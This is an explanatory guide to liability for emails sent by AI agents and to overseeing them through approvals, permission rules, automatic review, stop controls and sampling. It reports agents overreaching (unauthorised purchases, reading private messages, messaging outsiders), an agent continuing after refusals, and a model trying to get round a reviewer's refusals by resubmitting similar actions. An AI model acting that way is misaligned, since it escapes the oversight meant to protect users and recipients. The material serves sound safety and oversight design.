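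If the organiser runs the workshop as part of a job, the employer usually counts as the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the personal data and has the main duties under the GDPR. Employers are also generally liable to outsiders for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Under CAN-SPAM, both the company whose product an email promotes and the company that sends it can be responsible, and hiring someone else to run the campaign doesn't remove that responsibility. The employer's responsibility is less clear when an employee connects a work mailbox to an agent against company policy, because it depends on how closely the messages relate to the job.

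A software provider that handles contacts on the organiser's behalf usually counts as a processor under the GDPR, with its own duties to protect the data and follow the organiser's instructions. If it uses the contacts for its own purposes, it becomes responsible for that use as a controller. Its terms of service may require the user to pay for the agent's mistakes, but those terms don't prevent the specialists, who never agreed to them, from making a claim against the provider.

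It is much less certain that such a claim would succeed. A new EU product liability law treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for injury, damage to private property and some lost data, but not for embarrassment at receiving a badly judged email. A negligence claim would face similar difficulties, because courts are often reluctant to award damages without injury or property damage.

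The law is also unclear on whether an agent's promises bind the person using it. Suppose the agent tells Lind that the organiser will pay his €300 train fare, and he buys the ticket. US law allows electronic agents to form contracts without a person reviewing each step, but someone must still be legally responsible for what the software did. An employer is often bound by an employee's unauthorised promise if the employer made the employee appear to have authority. Lind could make a similar argument, because the offer came from the organiser's account. The organiser could reply that the agent had instructions not to discuss money, but Lind had no way to know that.

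A Canadian case suggests how a court might see it. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and a chatbot on a company's website is different from an agent in someone's mailbox. Still, to refuse Lind's claim, an organiser would have to explain why Lind should bear the cost of a mistake by software he didn't choose.

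## Human approval, sampling and automatic review

The organiser or an employer is usually responsible for what an agent sends, so someone should check its work before specialists see it. Careful reading takes time, and people who approve many similar requests tend to stop reading them. Automatic review doesn't have this problem, but it covers only some actions and can miss mistakes that don't appear in the record it checks. The organiser can combine several partial checks for 200 invitations in under two hours, not counting the time spent on messages that have to be sent by hand.

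| Form of oversight | What the checker sees | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft-only access | Each draft, when the organiser opens it to send it | Wrong names and dates, clumsy text | Errors in drafts the organiser sends without reading |
| Approval of each message | One recipient and one text at a time | A message to an unexpected person | Problems that appear only when messages are compared |
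| Approval of a batch | The list, the shared text and some examples | Mistakes in every message | Mistakes in personal paragraphs |
| Standing rules | The type of action and its details, such as the address | Anything a rule forbids outright | A bad message of a permitted type |
| Live watching | The agent's screen or log | An agent that is stuck or on the wrong page | Tool calls that finish before anyone can react |
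| Sampling | A random selection of messages | Faults that many messages share | Rare faults |
| Automatic review | The requested action and a record of the job | Actions that conflict with the user's instructions | Reasonable requests based on wrong facts |
| Stop control | Nothing by itself | Further messages, once someone notices a problem | Messages that have already gone out |

### Drafts, single approvals and batches

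If an agent can only create drafts and can't also reach the mailbox through a browser, a person has to send every message. That person may still press Send without reading the draft.

Approving each message has the same weakness. Reading messages one at a time can also hide duplicates. If the agent drafts invitations to both Anna Berg's work and private addresses, each looks fine by itself, and the organiser may not remember the first when the second appears 80 messages later.

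It helps to ask for approval only when it matters. The *Operator System Card* says that OpenAI ranked Operator's actions by how much harm they could do and how easy they were to reverse. By that test, sending an email needs approval, but opening a profile or saving a draft doesn't. If the harness asks about profiles and drafts too, the organiser is more likely to approve a request to send an email without reading it.

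Batch approval works better in stages. The organiser can approve the list before the agent researches anyone, then the shared text, then some finished examples. A wrong name takes seconds to remove at the first stage, but by the last stage the agent has already researched that person and written them a message. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end.

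### An experiment with users' own rules

Standing rules could mean fewer approvals, because the organiser decides once what the agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent handled email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The agent attempted 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

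One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model had reviewed the actions in advance. It allowed eight and referred ten to the user, including all seven overreaching ones. People in the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

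| Group | People | Overreach blocked | Approval requests per person | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model reviewed actions first | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection, mainly because 114 of their 140 rules were "ask" rules. When the agent asked them about an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the group that had to review every action. Only 15 overreaching actions went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule, while a person approved 133.

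It isn't clear why the rule writers approved so many of the actions they saw. They may have thought their rules had already dealt with the dangerous ones. They also saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about, so the approval rates aren't directly comparable. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, which suggests that an organiser's sense of control is a poor measure of safety.

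"Never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions without requiring another decision, but they also blocked 11 actions that the tasks needed. A firm rule can also protect people from their own later decisions. Before the simulation, participants said how the agent should handle some example actions. In the group with rules, 56 requests involved an overreaching action that the person had said the agent should never take, and people approved 24 of those requests.

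The automatic reviewer flagged all the overreaching actions, but people in the second group approved 46% of them. Referring flagged actions to a person therefore protects the user only when that person makes the right decision.

Yan's evidence for a difference between writing rules and approving every action is fairly strong, but the difference between writing rules and having a model review actions first could be due to chance. Participants had nothing at stake and spent about 11 minutes on the whole study. Yan also put all the later recruits in the rules group instead of assigning them at random, though results were similar among the earlier recruits.

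One of the seven overreaching actions was calling the airport to confirm the flight. In the first group, 30 of the 34 people approved the call, so it is a doubtful example of overreach. That group blocked the other six actions 68% of the time.

With an "ask" rule for sending messages, the workshop organiser would get an approval request for every invitation. Rules that settle most cases would be better, such as allowing one invitation to each address on the list and blocking messages to any other address. The organiser could keep "ask" for a few unusual cases, such as a reply that mentions money. Yan suggests a similar approach, in which the software detects repeated approvals for one recipient and offers to allow messages to that person while still asking about new recipients.

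The harness also needs a label for what each tool does before it can apply a rule. Yan tested a model that assigned these labels from the tools' descriptions. In a simulation with a deliberately difficult set of tools, "never" rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked. The developer of an outreach harness can avoid this problem by hand-labeling the few tools that send messages.

### How attention fades

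Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions, but people who use agents at work may face that many in a morning. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

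A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher, since people were describing their own behaviour. One interviewee "stopped caring" after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar permissions. Another, who described having three hours to deliver some work, said, "I'm not going to read anything."

About 77% of participants checked more carefully when the agent made requests to change or delete files or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected.

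The same factors affected how they monitored the agent's work. Around 69% said they stepped in while the agent was working, 52% checked the result at the end and 40% let it run with little monitoring, with some overlap between the groups. They watched more closely when a task was important or risky, and 32% watched less once an agent had proved reliable. About 42% sometimes skipped the agent's account of its reasoning because they were short of time, tired or overwhelmed by the amount of text.

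The respondents were volunteers who mostly supervised coding, where a person can often undo a bad change. Some people might be more careful with emails, which they can't take back. But a queue of invitations is especially likely to cause fatigue, because the requests look alike and nearly all are fine. If four of the 200 are faulty, the organiser might approve 50 good ones before reaching the first bad one. The harness could help by showing unusual messages first, such as those to people with common names or to addresses the agent changed.

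The harness also shouldn't treat repeated approval as permission to stop asking. An organiser who approves 50 invitations in a row may have stopped reading them, so the harness should still ask before sending the other 150.

Refusals can be unclear too. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Likewise, if the organiser refuses a letter to Berg's head of department, the agent might write to one of her colleagues instead. A clearer answer would be "don't contact anyone else about Anna Berg".

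### Watching and stopping

Watching an agent live works only if the user notices when something goes wrong. In the study of Operator and Manus by Shome and colleagues, 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a site blocking the agent as a bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and many participants did not realise that it had failed. Some wanted regular updates and others wanted only the result, but both groups found the logs hard to read because important steps looked the same as the rest of the text. One participant asked for "a pause button if it's going off the rails".

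Those agents are now old, and newer products may report problems more clearly. Watching an agent still works better for browser work than for tool calls. An organiser can see an agent open the wrong profile and intervene before it types the message, whereas a mail tool can send an email before the organiser has finished reading the address.

A stop control is more useful when the agent sends slowly. At one email every three minutes, if someone takes ten minutes to notice a problem, only three or four more emails go out. The control also has to cover messages already scheduled on a sending platform, because the platform may send them even after the agent stops.

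The organiser may want to withdraw one permission without stopping the whole job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which permissions or the scope of a task changed while a Dot was working. The Dot responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which permissions explicitly changed. This is encouraging, but 17 successes in 17 cases are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 16%, so the organiser should also block the action in the harness.

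Old permissions can also affect later jobs. In another test, Dots worked through a series of related tasks with different limits, often without being told that the limits had changed. When the number of tasks in between rose from five to ten, the share of runs with a moderate breach of those limits rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. An organiser who uses the same agent for a spring workshop and an autumn one should restate the rules for the second.

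### How automatic review works

OpenAI's Codex offers automatic review, in which a second agent replaces the person who would otherwise approve an action. Codex normally works in a sandbox, an environment where it can act freely within set limits. When it needs to go beyond those limits, it submits a request, and the second agent decides whether to allow it.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the user's messages, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action Codex proposes. It doesn't see the main agent's hidden reasoning. If the reviewer refuses the action, Codex has to find a safer approach or ask the user, and three refusals in a row end the agent's turn.

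The reviewer examines only actions that would otherwise need approval. If the organiser has allowed the mail tool to send without asking, the reviewer may never see the invitations. For browsers, OpenAI lists access to a new website as a trigger for review, but not each click on a site the agent is already allowed to use. An organiser who wants a second agent to check messages must therefore keep the approval requirement for sending them.

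OpenAI introduced automatic review partly because frequent approval requests led people to weaken their own protection. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that some users switched off the sandbox, while others allowed any command that began with "python". In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 would have needed a person's approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer approach in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

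In tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. It refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent was overeager, and 99.3% of artificial prompt injections. If it did equally well on outreach, it would hold back about two of 200 good invitations and let through about one in ten overreaching messages. But artificial cases may be easier to recognise than real ones. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and warn that it can't guarantee security.

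A reviewer could probably catch the letter to Berg's head of department, because the record would contain the organiser's instruction to contact only people on the list. It would have much more trouble catching an invitation to the wrong Anna Berg, because the request would look legitimate unless the record also mentioned the right one. In OpenAI's test of a reviewer for Dots, the reviewer did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorised an action.

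### What OpenAI's safety benchmark shows

In September 2026, OpenAI published the results of an internal benchmark for agents that operate computers. The scores are the rates of bad outcomes, so lower is better:

| Model | Without automatic review | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Automatic review prevented about four-fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's bad outcomes but only a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's. Astra without a reviewer did better than Sol with one. An organiser might therefore gain more from switching to a newer model than from adding a reviewer to an older one, though the newer model with a reviewer was safest.

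OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that were likely to make an agent misbehave, so the percentages don't show how often an ordinary job goes wrong. Such a test can show that a failure is possible, and it can compare two arrangements on the same tasks. The drop from 22.0% to 4.3% is good evidence that the reviewer stops many of Sol's mistakes. The drop from 2.4% to 1.8% is much weaker evidence, because in a test with 1,000 independent runs it would be a drop from 24 bad outcomes to 18, which could easily happen by chance.

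Comparisons between models require more caution. If OpenAI picked tasks that an older model tended to fail, that model would look worse than it is and a newer one would look better by comparison. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the result. The tests without review used a research configuration that Codex users don't encounter, with no confirmation requests.

The benchmark also doesn't measure how much useful work the reviewer blocks. A reviewer that refused every action might get a perfect safety score while being useless. The 99.1% approval rate suggests that the reviewer blocks little, but it came from different tasks and an earlier version of the reviewer.

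A related test in OpenAI's system card is closer to outreach because it includes email, messaging and sales software. It measured the effect of a confirmation policy, which tells the agent itself to ask before certain actions. With the policy, unauthorised messages to outsiders fell from 12.9% to 8.4% for Sol and from 1.7% to 1.4% for Astra. These tasks were adversarial too, but judging by Sol's remaining 8.4%, an older model seems to need more than an instruction to ask first.

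In another OpenAI test, Sol tried to get around the reviewer's refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by trying something very similar to the refused action, while Astra never did. In outreach, this would mean rewording a rejected message and resubmitting it.

### The arithmetic of sampling

If the organiser doesn't want to read everything, reading a random sample may seem like a reasonable compromise. Suppose four of the 200 invitations are faulty and the organiser reads 20. The sample misses all four only if they are among the 180 that nobody reads:

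```
180/200 × 179/199 × 178/198 × 177/197 = 0.654
```

The chance of finding at least one of the four faulty invitations is therefore about 35%. On average, the sample contains only 0.4 of them. The organiser would have to read 87 invitations for a 90% chance of finding one. These figures assume that the organiser recognises every fault. If they notice only 60% of the faults in the messages they read, the chance with 20 messages falls to 22%.

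A sample with no faults is weak evidence that the batch is good. If 26 invitations in a batch of 200 were faulty, a random sample of 20 would still contain no faulty ones about 5% of the time.

Sampling is much better at finding shared faults. If the agent left a gap in 40 invitations because its notes didn't mention a recent paper, a random sample of 20 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of those 40. Once the organiser has seen one gap, they can easily search for the others.

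When faults are rare, it is better to review the messages most likely to be wrong than a random sample. In the earlier example of a batch with 20 difficult invitations, those 20 contained an average of 3.8 of the roughly four faults. Reading them takes no longer than reading 20 at random, but covers nearly ten times as many faults. The organiser should still read some ordinary invitations in case they contain an unexpected problem.

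### A review plan for 200 invitations

The agent sends 140 invitations by email, and the organiser sends the other 60 by hand on the networking site. The times below are rough estimates.

| Step | Failure it addresses | Organiser's time |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 200 names, addresses and reasons for inviting people | Wrong people, duplicate entries, unsuitable guests | 33 minutes, at 10 seconds each |
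| Send a test email to a personal address and reply to it | Wrong sender name, broken links, replies that don't stop reminders | 10 minutes |
| Read the 20 riskiest emails against their sources | Shared names, changed addresses, invented papers | 20 minutes |
| Read and approve a first batch of 20 other emails, chosen at random | Faults that many invitations share | 10 minutes |
| Cap sending at one email every three minutes, set the stop rules and try the stop control | Runaway sending, duplicates, unwanted reminders | 10 minutes |
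| Compare the log with the Sent folder, bounces and replies | Lost invitations, duplicates, false reports of success | 20 minutes |

The organiser should wait a day or two after sending the first batch, so that if something is wrong with every email, only 20 people receive it instead of 140. The wait also has to be long enough for busy people to answer. If specialists normally reply 20% of the time, the chance that none of the 20 reply is only about 1%, so if nobody replies, the organiser should check whether the emails are going to spam.

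At one email every three minutes, the remaining 120 take six hours to send. Nobody has to watch them all, because at most 20 more emails go out in an hour when nobody is checking. A similar cap would have slowed the duplicate emails in Bullock's campaign and given her more time to notice them.

Any reply should stop further automatic messages to that person. A complaint, or a reply that points out a mistake, should pause the whole run until the organiser has looked at it. The harness should enforce both rules. The organiser should compare the records again before the agent sends any reminders.

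These checks take about an hour and 45 minutes. Sending the 60 networking messages by hand takes another two hours, for a total of roughly three hours and 45 minutes. If the organiser would otherwise spend six minutes researching and writing each of the 200 invitations, or 20 hours in all, the agent saves about 16 hours. This estimate leaves out the time spent instructing the agent and answering replies. The saving would be much smaller, or might disappear, if the organiser would otherwise send everyone the same letter by mail merge.

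The plan leaves 100 emails unread. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take another 50 minutes, which seems worthwhile for a single event given how much time the agent has already saved. The organiser could read them in several short sessions to stay alert. A company that sends 10,000 emails a week would need about 83 hours to read them all. It would have to rely more on firm rules and automatic review, and use sampling to measure how often its agent makes mistakes. If 2% of the emails were faulty, a weekly sample of 200 would contain about four of the 200 faulty emails. That would be enough to show a serious problem, but the sample would miss the other 196.
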